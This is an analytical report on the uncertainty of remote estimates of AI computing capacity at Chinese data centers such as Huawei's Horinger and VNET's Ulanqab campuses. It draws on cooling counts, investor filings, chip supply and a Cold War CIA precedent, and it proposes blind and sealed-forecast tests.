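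Building 5 is the newest running building at Horinger and by far the largest. If it were 32% full and the two older buildings 93% full, the site would have about 68,000 H100e. There is also reason to expect fuller racks, since Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in China alongside a shortage of AI capacity. The district's empty racks may therefore mostly be in older or less powerful data centers.

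The discount may also count some empty space twice. In February 2025 Building 4 was complete except for several cooling towers, which were in place by March 2026. If Huawei adds towers as the racks fill up, the cooling count already reflects occupancy. But the towers may have been just the last part of construction. Cottier and Bye saw no change in the cooling units in the South zone for at least six months before August 18, 2026, so Huawei doesn't seem to have been adding them continuously.

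### The US error range and Horinger's

Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 can't go straight next to Horinger's 90% interval. It first needs converting to a 90% range. If the errors are lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as before), the range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.282:

ln F = ln 1.4 × 1.645 / 1.282 = 0.432, so F = 1.54

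A 100 MW estimate would then have a 90% range of about 65 to 154 MW.

On a logarithmic scale, Horinger's interval extends further below the central estimate (a factor of 2.25) than above it (a factor of 1.74). Half its width is ½ × ln(141/36) = 0.683, the same as for a symmetric range extending a factor of 1.98 in each direction.

If the power error at Horinger is as large as Epoch AI's usual one and independent of the other errors, the extra uncertainty follows from subtracting the squares:

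√(0.683² − 0.432²) = 0.529, or a factor of 1.70

| | What the range describes | 90% factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's usual range, converted | IT power | 1.54 |
| Horinger | Compute | 1.98 |
| Extra uncertainty at Horinger | Everything after power | 1.70 |

The first row is about power and the second about compute, so the 1.70 includes uncertainty about chip type, power per chip and occupancy. These are also uncertain at a US site whose owner has disclosed nothing, so the 1.70 doesn't isolate the effect of moving from the US to China. A fair comparison would need a range for compute at US sites with undisclosed chips, checked against later disclosures, which the Memphis and Abilene tests don't provide.

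As a rough guide to such a range, errors in chip type, overhead and occupancy at the illustrative B200 site combine to an 80% factor of 1.62. Horinger's factor of 1.70 at 90% corresponds to 1.51 at 80%, so its interval allows slightly less for these errors than the American-style example does. A smaller allowance is defensible for chip type, because Huawei makes the chips it installs and the main uncertainty is their generation, but it is harder to defend for occupancy and power per chip.

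### Is Horinger's interval wide enough?

Nobody has checked the accuracy of the Horinger estimate, because Huawei has not published a chip count or power figure for these buildings. The next best test is to change the assumptions and see whether the result stays between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e.

| Changed assumption | Result | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| All racks are full | 107,000 | Yes |
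| Only 32% of racks are occupied | 34,000 | Just below |
| Compute per megawatt is 17% higher | 95,000 | Yes |
| Cooling units have half the estimated capacity | 41,000 | Yes |
| Cooling units have twice the estimated capacity | 162,000 | No |
| Racks are full, compute per megawatt is 17% higher, and the cooling estimate is 13% too low | 144,000 | Just above |

The 17% is the gap between Horinger and another Inner Mongolian site in Epoch AI's database, and the 13% is the average shortfall of the two cooling estimates at Colossus 2. None of the three changes in the last row is implausible, but all three would have to be right. A 90% interval should also miss the true value in one case out of ten.

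So the interval looks reasonable for ordinary errors, but it seems too narrow for errors from mislabeled equipment, like the fourfold one at Fairwater. Horinger also has no utility statement or securities filing that we could use to catch such an error.

A cautious reader could treat the published interval as an 80% range, which would make the 90% range about 30,000 to 171,000 H100e. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would be far smaller than Colossus 2, the largest US site, so the uncertainty matters more for ranking Chinese sites than for comparing Horinger with Colossus 2.

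The first real test may come from Building 6, which Huawei is building in the South zone. According to Epoch AI, it can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and will use Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's projection implies about 178 MW of IT power for a full building. Once the cooling equipment is installed, analysts could count it and publish a power estimate before comparing that estimate with the power 100,000 chips would need. This would test the cooling model against a reported chip capacity, although the power per chip would still be assumed.

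Epoch AI projects that Building 6 will raise Horinger's power by 63%, from 216 to 351 MW, but its compute by only 36%, from 104,000 to 141,000 H100e. At Google's Omaha site, by contrast, compute should grow much faster than power. An analyst who assumed Building 6 would use older 910C chips would estimate its compute at about 66,000 H100e instead of 37,000, which is too high by a factor of 1.8.

### Ulanqab and the assumed chip

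Cottier and Bye consider only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's campus in Wuhu. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the Ulanqab site at 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e.

VNET is only the landlord. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. The guess is sensible because Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. Yahoo! Finance's *Why ByteDance's Reported Data Center Order Could Be a Major Win* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that ByteDance ordered about 500 MW from VNET. But that report is from March 2026, after the four running buildings at Ulanqab were complete, and doesn't link the order to a specific campus.

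The chip type is also an inference. Epoch AI assumes the data center uses Ascend 910Cs, and the table shows estimates for other chips at the same 221 MW. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Its row assumes 400 watts per chip and the same overhead as the H100. The H100 and B200 rows use the same power per chip as the earlier 100 MW comparison.

| Chip at Ulanqab | Number of chips | H100e |
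|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 272,000 | 41,000 |
| Ascend 910C (Epoch AI's assumption) | 162,000 | 123,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 156,000 | 156,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 106,000 | 265,000 |

The results differ by a factor of 6.5, although every row uses the same power. The B200 row is hard to believe for a single campus with a US-listed landlord. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that smugglers have brought about 452,000 H100e into China, and filling Ulanqab with B200s would take well over half of that.

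H20s are much harder to rule out. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, and filling Ulanqab would take 18% of those. Most of its buildings were not complete until August and September, but a large buyer could have stored chips or moved them from elsewhere. The biggest risk is therefore that Epoch AI's estimate of 123,000 H100e is too high by up to a factor of three.

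Restricted chips can't be ruled out at every site, however. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved data centers that companies planned to fill with H100s and H200s. US export policy could also change the default assumption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that US exports of three million H200s to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

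### Two sites with different rules

Ulanqab appears to have about 1.5 times as much compute as Horinger, but most or all of this difference may come from how Epoch AI calculated the two figures. Epoch AI doesn't mention an occupancy discount for Ulanqab. Applying Horinger's 76% occupancy rate would lower Ulanqab's IT power from 221 to 168 MW.

The two estimates also convert power to compute differently. Ulanqab has 557 H100e per megawatt, while Horinger has 476 overall and 489 in the buildings with only 910Cs, so the same chip gives 14% more compute per megawatt at Ulanqab. Epoch AI's allowance for equipment outside the servers is also 14%, so one calculation may include the allowance and the other may not, though the match could be a coincidence.

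With Horinger's discount and 489 H100e per megawatt, Ulanqab would have about 82,000 H100e, nearly the same as Horinger's 81,000. Either set of rules may be more accurate, but a ranking of Chinese sites should use the same set for Huawei and VNET.

### VNET's accounts as a test

Unlike Horinger, Ulanqab has a landlord that reports megawatts to US investors. The reports cover the whole company rather than individual campuses, but they still put an upper limit on how many megawatts customers could have been using at Ulanqab.

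Epoch AI dates the start of operations to July 1, 2025 for Building 1, November 1 for Buildings 2 and 5, and December 1 for Building 4. The last three have a combined 183 MW. They were structurally complete in August and September, and Epoch AI assumed that each started running three months later. It doesn't cite moving fans or vapor as evidence, though it does for Horinger.

| VNET's capacity for large tenants | In service | Used by customers |
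|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2025 | 674 MW | 511 MW |
| December 31, 2025 | 889 MW | 623 MW |
| June 30, 2026 | 1,007 MW | 744 MW |

The middle row comes from VNET's results for 2025, and the others from the mid-2026 results of VNET (2026). Customers' use across all VNET sites grew by 112 MW in the second half of 2025, less than the 183 MW that Epoch AI dates to those months at Ulanqab alone. Even if all the growth was at Ulanqab and Building 1's 38 MW was already in use by June 30, customers would have been using 150 MW there at the end of the year, and Epoch AI's 221 MW would be too high by a factor of about 1.5.

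The figures may differ because customers left other VNET sites or because VNET reports part of the campus separately. VNET doesn't say whether its megawatts are IT power or facility power, but if they are facility power, the gap is even larger. Most likely, the buildings existed but the dates were too early. Capacity in service grew by 215 MW in the same half-year, enough for all three buildings. Customers' use grew by 233 MW in the year to June 2026, enough to fill them.

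The three-month rule would have put Horinger's Building 4 in use a year too early. The building was complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI doesn't consider it fully operational until May 2026. An analyst should have taken the missing towers as a sign that it wasn't ready, but there would be no such sign if a building lacked only chips.

VNET's figures were public before Epoch AI last updated its page, so this isn't strictly an out-of-sample test. But Epoch AI doesn't list company disclosures among the inputs to its Ulanqab timeline, and its figures differ from VNET's, which makes it less likely that it relied on them. Few Chinese sites allow even this imperfect comparison. Everlyn and colleagues say that VNET and GDS are the only Chinese data center landlords listed in the US, and that the two won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between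 2024 and 2026.

### Sites that nobody has counted

Some data centers are missing from the database, and an error range for Horinger doesn't account for them. Epoch AI estimated that the database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at its launch in November 2025. That estimate has since risen to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Estimating a world total from the current database requires multiplying its total by 2.2, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.3. Half the interval's width on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 1.62, slightly more than the 1.54 for power at a single site. Errors at individual sites partly cancel when many sites are added together, but an error in the multiplier does not, so missing sites probably add more error to totals than miscounted chillers do.

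The 46% coverage figure is for the whole world, and coverage of China is probably lower, since most of the sites are in the US. ChinaTalk's estimates add up to about 1.8 million H100e physically in China. Horinger and Ulanqab together have 11% of that, or about 16% with Wuhu if it is as large as Horinger. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the US, which improves coverage, but it acknowledges that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

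Large sites can also be hard to compare with Horinger. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision, a Chinese energy company, has completed what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, in the same city as VNET's campus. Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs and don't name this facility among the sites likely to match Horinger. Perhaps it had few chips, or "single-unit" is a narrow category. A planned site might also match Horinger. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with a plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 implies roughly 0.49 H100e per chip, so 160,000 chips would provide about 78,000 H100e, almost exactly Horinger's current size.

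These examples are all visible buildings that someone has announced or reported. Sites whose owners try to hide them are a separate problem.

### Why national figures differ by a factor of 15

Everlyn and colleagues found a fifteenfold spread in published figures for China's data center capacity, which is much larger than any error range for a single site. Much of the spread could come from analysts counting different things, so it doesn't mean that they misread individual buildings by a factor of 15.

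They track over 24 GW of existing capacity, about 20 GW of projects with dates, and about 30 GW of announced projects. Adding all three gives 74 GW, about three times the existing capacity, without any error in measurement. That would still leave a factor of five to explain. Some estimates may leave out the state telecom carriers, which own a third of national capacity, or count only racks in use.

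Even an exact national power figure would be of limited use for estimating AI capacity, because most data centers aren't full of AI chips. At Horinger's 476 H100e per megawatt, the 1.8 million H100e in China would need about 3.8 GW of IT power, a sixth of the 24 GW.

### Checking sites against the supply of chips

A site can't hold more chips than its owner could have obtained, so national supply limits site estimates. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Allowing four months for installation, they calculate that Horinger had 11% of all 910Cs by August, a share they consider plausible.

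This check is weak for a single site. The top of Horinger's interval, 141,000 H100e, would need about 186,000 910Cs, or 20% of the supply, which would also have seemed possible for the chipmaker's own flagship data center. The check becomes more useful as the analyst adds sites. Horinger and Ulanqab together would have 267,000 910Cs, or 29% of the supply, and Wuhu might raise this to 41%. With a few more sites of this size, it would be hard to maintain the assumption that they all use 910Cs.

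Official totals provide another limit on the estimates. According to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), Inner Mongolia's computing capacity reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026. Xinhua doesn't say whether this means 8-bit or 16-bit operations. If it means 8-bit, the regional total would be about 183,000 H100e. That is less than the combined estimate of 204,000 for Horinger and Ulanqab, so the estimate for at least one site would have to be too high. If it means 16-bit, at which an H100 is half as fast, the regional total would be about 367,000 H100e, and the two sites would account for 56% of it.

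The 16-bit reading seems more likely, because *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official national total as 788,000 petaflops in 16-bit format by June 2025. Under that reading, the two estimates pass the check. But official statistics may include non-AI computers and leave out smuggled chips, so the true limit could be lower or higher.

For China as a whole, ChinaTalk's supply count is close to the official figures. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that gives 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing for the end of 2025. If this is also a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China. However, the speech's figure is double the official one from six months earlier, so the definition may have changed.

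ChinaTalk's headline figure is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, because it includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, which satellite images of China would not show. Its 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million, and a separate estimate of how much computing China's AI models need also came to about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right within an order of magnitude. It raised its median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single smuggling case.

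### Where the supply check is circular

The count of 105,000 910Cs at Horinger comes mainly from cooling equipment and power per chip, so comparing it with national sales does test the count, though weakly. The comparison doesn't test the chip type, because Epoch AI chose the 910C based on the same sales estimates, which show that Huawei was selling mostly 910Cs at the time.

ChinaTalk takes its totals of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs from Epoch AI's data, so it isn't an independent check on Huawei's sales either. Its 910C total is lower than Cottier and Bye's 907,000, probably because it's older. If Epoch AI had overestimated Huawei's output, both estimates would be too high.

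The coverage figure has a similar weakness. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the estimated compute at its known sites by the total from its chip sales data. If the site estimates were all 30% too high and the true coverage were 35%, the calculation would still give 46%. The unknown sites would then seem to hold less compute than they do, and the total would not show the error.

A better check would start from manufacturing instead of sales estimates or buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicts a bottleneck in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. Huawei can't finish more Ascends than it has memory for, so an estimate of its memory supply would put an upper limit on the number of Ascends in all its customers' data centers, including those no analyst has found.

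## When the observed party does not want to be measured

A limit based on Huawei's memory supply would hold even for data centers whose owners want to keep them secret. Secrecy can more easily undermine estimates based on cooling equipment and permits.

Some sites are merely undocumented. Nobody has published a permit or an investor filing, so the analyst has to guess more and the error range gets wider. Much of the opacity that Everlyn and colleagues describe in China comes from this lack of documents.

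Other owners may know what analysts look for and use that knowledge to push an estimate in whichever direction they want. Suppose 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 when nobody interferes. If an owner makes a site look smaller by a further factor of 1.4, the stated range will contain the true value only 49% of the time. With a factor of 2, that drops to 9%.

Averaging across sites doesn't remove deliberate distortion. Over 20 sites, the average of ordinary errors has an 80% range of only a factor of 1.08. If all 20 owners had shifted the estimates of their sites by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the analyst's total would be wrong by that factor but would look very precise.

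### Why US tests can't measure deception

The companies in the US tests had little reason to defeat remote estimates. SpaceX was seeking investors, Crusoe was advertising its buildings, and Musk announced a gigawatt for Colossus 2 before the site had enough cooling for that much power. Meta was more secretive in Louisiana, but it only kept a name and a number out of documents, and its buildings were in plain view.

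The tests also have a selection effect, because they can only include sites whose capacity somebody has disclosed, and owners who disclose are probably the least likely to be hiding anything. Testing 50 more American sites would therefore give a much better idea of ordinary errors but reveal almost nothing about errors caused by deliberate concealment.

The estimates may also become less accurate, because an owner designing a data center today can look up which features the analysts count and what formulas they use. xAI, by contrast, had installed its first chillers at Colossus 2 by September 2025, two months before Epoch AI launched its database.

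Horinger's first buildings are about as old as Colossus 2, and Huawei has not hidden their cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye's range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e therefore probably only needs to account for missing documents. It would be too narrow if the owner were trying to mislead them.

### Can a large cluster be hidden?

Heat is the main obstacle to hiding a cluster. When Epoch AI launched its database, it argued that the chillers needed to protect billions of dollars of equipment are hard to conceal. Even a fairly small cluster can stand out from above if a row of cooling towers sits beside a small building. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 10,000 H100e need about 10 MW and fit into roughly 2,000 square meters. In the US, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

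A large data center also needs power lines, which are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that even free satellite pictures show the transmission lines of aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of electricity. A large site takes a year or more to build, and cleared land and construction vehicles are out in the open for much of that time. Planet Labs alone has about 200 satellites that can photograph much of the Earth every day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

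*How to Catch a GPU* describes the best evidence on discovery, a test of an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. But this is a single test, and there's no indication that anyone had tried to disguise the buildings.

These arguments are all about the size of a single site, but a country's total can be large without any large sites. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. Smaller data centers in existing buildings or city centers may also lack the features that analysts look for, according to the Federation of American Scientists study. Including smaller sites also adds many candidates. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

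Less efficient chips make hiding harder. An owner with Ascend 910Cs would need about 15 sites of 10 MW to match Horinger's 81,000 H100e, about twice as many as with B200s, and each site would need its own power connection and staff. Spreading chips out also makes it harder to use them all for one training run, although *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that this will matter less as training methods improve and need less communication between chips. Spreading them out has little effect on serving customers.

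Chip supply limits how much computing capacity could be hidden, but the limit is high. Epoch AI's data links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that more work would explain much of the rest and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they would have nearly as much computing capacity as Colossus 2.

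So another Horinger would be very hard to hide on a single campus, but the same capacity spread across many ordinary buildings would be much easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes, a bit more cautiously, that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, and it calls deliberate concealment "under-investigated". Scientific American reports that militaries are learning new ways to fool commercial satellites, and builders of secret data centers could build on those methods.

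An owner may not need to hide the building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

### Owners who want to look bigger

The observed party could just as well exaggerate. A company may want to impress investors or customers, and a government may want its rivals to think export controls have failed. The Federation of American Scientists study notes that early announcements can serve as publicity, which may explain the premature press release in Ajman.

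| Owner's aim | Power estimate | Compute estimate | Date estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look smaller | Too low, and some sites are missing | Too low | Too late |
| Look bigger | Too high if analysts trust announcements | Too high, especially if racks are empty | Too early |
| Hide restricted chips that are faster than domestic ones | About right | Too low | About right |

Pictures are good at exposing inflated announcements, because a company can't run chips it can't cool, but they are much worse at showing that a finished building has few chips in it. By Epoch AI's cost model, an empty data center costs about a third as much as a full one. A building could also be empty without any intent to deceive, for example if the chips were late.

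Companies in the same country can have different motives. Huawei sells AI chips and gains from seeming to have plenty of them, while a company with smuggled Nvidia chips has reason to keep quiet about them. An analyst who added 30% to every Chinese estimate to allow for secrecy might improve the estimate for the second company but make Huawei's worse.

### A censored photograph of the Urals grid

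The Cold War provides some evidence about owners who didn't want to be measured. In the 1950s the CIA tried to find out how much electricity Soviet nuclear plants used, because that would indicate how much uranium-235 or plutonium they could make.

Henry Lowenhaupt, of the agency's Nuclear Energy Division, had hoped to photograph the plants from the air. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, he recalls persuading an Air Force representative to propose flying a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused permission in December 1949.

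In August 1958 Lowenhaupt's colleague Charles Reeves, who had previously controlled power flows for Boston's electric company, found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room of the Urals grid, with a diagram of power stations and transmission lines covering the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how Reeves read it anyway:

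1. Reeves recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm, because its connections matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal.
2. From there, Reeves followed the lines to neighboring stations and compared the number of generators on each panel with other sources. A British delegation had seen five generators at one station and eight at another, and the panels agreed.
3. Other documents filled the gaps. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at the uranium enrichment plant in Verkh Neyvinsk instead.
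4. Reeves then used the lines and generating stations to calculate how much power reached each nuclear site.

The work took about five months. Reeves counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, and also used reports from returned prisoners of war and pictures taken from balloons. In April 1959 Reeves estimated the power supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%, and to the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%.

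Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. Judging by the pictures, the estimate was about 10% too high, a factor error of 1.1, which was within the stated range. This was a fairer test than most of those at US data centers, because Reeves gave an error range in advance and couldn't have used the pictures against which the estimate was later checked.

This is still only one result. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so the reactor estimate went unchecked. The U-2 figure was also a remote estimate rather than a meter reading. People are more likely to write up their successes, although Lowenhaupt admits that intelligence analysts seldom get such confirmation.

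Soviet censorship delayed the estimate but did not make it badly wrong, probably because the Verkh Neyvinsk plant was too big for censors to remove every trace of it. The plant alone needed about a seventh of the power capacity available in the Urals, which an early CIA survey based on satellite photographs put at about 6,500 MW.

### The right power and the wrong technology

The CIA still didn't know how the plant used its electricity. The known Soviet method of enriching uranium was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of power. Centrifuges separate the gas by spinning it and need a small fraction of that power.

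In a 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged significant production with centrifuges unlikely, partly because of the size of the diffusion plants. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* shows that this was wrong. A pilot centrifuge plant had started up in 1957 in the closed city of Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk, and a full industrial plant was operating there by 1964. US intelligence had missed the new technology at the same site where Reeves's power estimate was only 10% off.

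According to Bukharin, by 1965 US analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the diffusion plants, but were very uncertain about the plants' efficiency and therefore their uranium output.

This mattered more as the Soviet Union installed more centrifuges. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, estimates that centrifuges did about 70% of all Soviet enrichment work until 1988. An analyst who counted only diffusion over that period would have underestimated the total by a factor of about 3.3. The error in 1964 must have been much smaller, since the Soviet Union was only beginning to use centrifuges on an industrial scale. Podvig's figures don't show when US analysts corrected their view.

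Soviet officials wanted this underestimate. Nickolai Sinev, who led the centrifuge design work in the 1950s, recalled that an Austrian engineer left the Soviet project, went home and patented a centrifuge in the West. The officials decided not to object to the patent, so that foreigners would keep assuming that the Soviet Union relied on diffusion.

In an AI data center, the closest equivalent is the chip type. An owner who can't hide 200 MW of cooling equipment can still avoid disclosing which chips it uses, and at Ulanqab the fastest candidate chip is 6.5 times as fast as the slowest. The Soviet record also supports the worry about small sites. By 1965, US intelligence had found every plant that produced uranium or plutonium for weapons, but it may not have known about the component factories and research institutes in Moscow and other large cities, which had no distinctive features.

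The comparison with the Soviet nuclear cities probably exaggerates how secretive China is about data centers. Those cities didn't appear on maps, and guards patrolled their fences. But VNET reports its capacity to American investors, and a local government published a notice when one of Huawei's buildings at Horinger was finished.

### Tests that would narrow the gap

The easiest improvement would be blind estimates of US sites. An organizer would give analysts satellite images, withhold everything the owner had disclosed, and ask them to estimate power, chip count and start date, each with an 80% range. The analysts shouldn't recognize the site, so the test would have to exclude Colossus and Abilene.

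About 20 sites would usually be enough to tell a well-calibrated analyst from an overconfident one. If the organizer required at least 14 of the 20 true values to fall inside the analyst's ranges, an analyst whose ranges contain the truth 80% of the time would pass in 91% of cases, while an overconfident analyst whose ranges contain it only half the time would pass in 6%. Of the work on the sites in Memphis, Abilene and Louisiana, the 2025 chiller counts at Colossus 2 came closest to such a test, but those analysts knew whose building it was.

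Blind tests would still measure only ordinary errors. To measure the effect of deception, the organizer could assign a second team to mislead the analysts by changing some of the evidence they receive. The score would be the difference in average factor error between sites with altered evidence and sites with unaltered evidence. With ordinary errors of the size Epoch AI reports, ten sites of each kind should be enough to detect a shift by a factor of 1.4, but detecting a factor of 1.1 would take more than 100 of each. The organizer would have to keep some of the results private because they would show which deceptions work. A few volunteers editing files have far less money and time than a government, so the result would be a lower limit on what a determined owner could do.

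Sites in other countries could show how well the methods work on unfamiliar designs. The methods have been tested at Ajman, but only for construction dates, and VNET's company-wide accounts offer a rough check on Ulanqab. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, which Epoch AI lists as the world's fifth-largest AI data center, with 473 MW of IT power, may be a better candidate. DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, one of the two Chinese landlords listed in the US, so its buildings may resemble Chinese ones more than Google's do. The test would only be possible if DayOne, a customer or the local utility published a figure for the campus.

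For China itself, analysts could seal their forecasts by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file containing their estimate, then releasing the file once a reliable figure appears. Anyone could then check that the estimate hadn't changed, and the cluster's owner couldn't react to it before the file's release. Reeves's 1959 estimate was effectively a sealed forecast, because it was secret and the U-2 pictures came later.

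Public forecasts are nearly as good where the owner has no reason to react to them. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five US sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those dates with Epoch's IT power figures from about a year later, using a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for the others.

| Site | Predicted month in 2026 | Later IT power | Implied facility power |
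|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (now Fairwater Atlanta) | March, borderline | 636 MW | 890 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | May | At most 473 MW | At most 662 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1,154 MW |

Prometheus isn't among the five largest sites in the newer data, so its power is at most the 473 MW of the fifth-largest site. Two of the five sites predicted to reach 1 GW were therefore still below it many months after the predicted date, and Abilene passed 1 GW about four months late. These scores again rely on Epoch AI's later estimates.

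None of these tests has both an owner with a real reason to mislead and a reliable figure to check the estimate against. Inspections under an international agreement could provide both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting suspect sites and checking data center designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants. If governments agree to this, analysts could submit a sealed estimate for each site before the inspectors arrive. The results would still make remote estimates look somewhat more reliable than they would be without inspections, because a government that expects inspectors has less reason to try deception.
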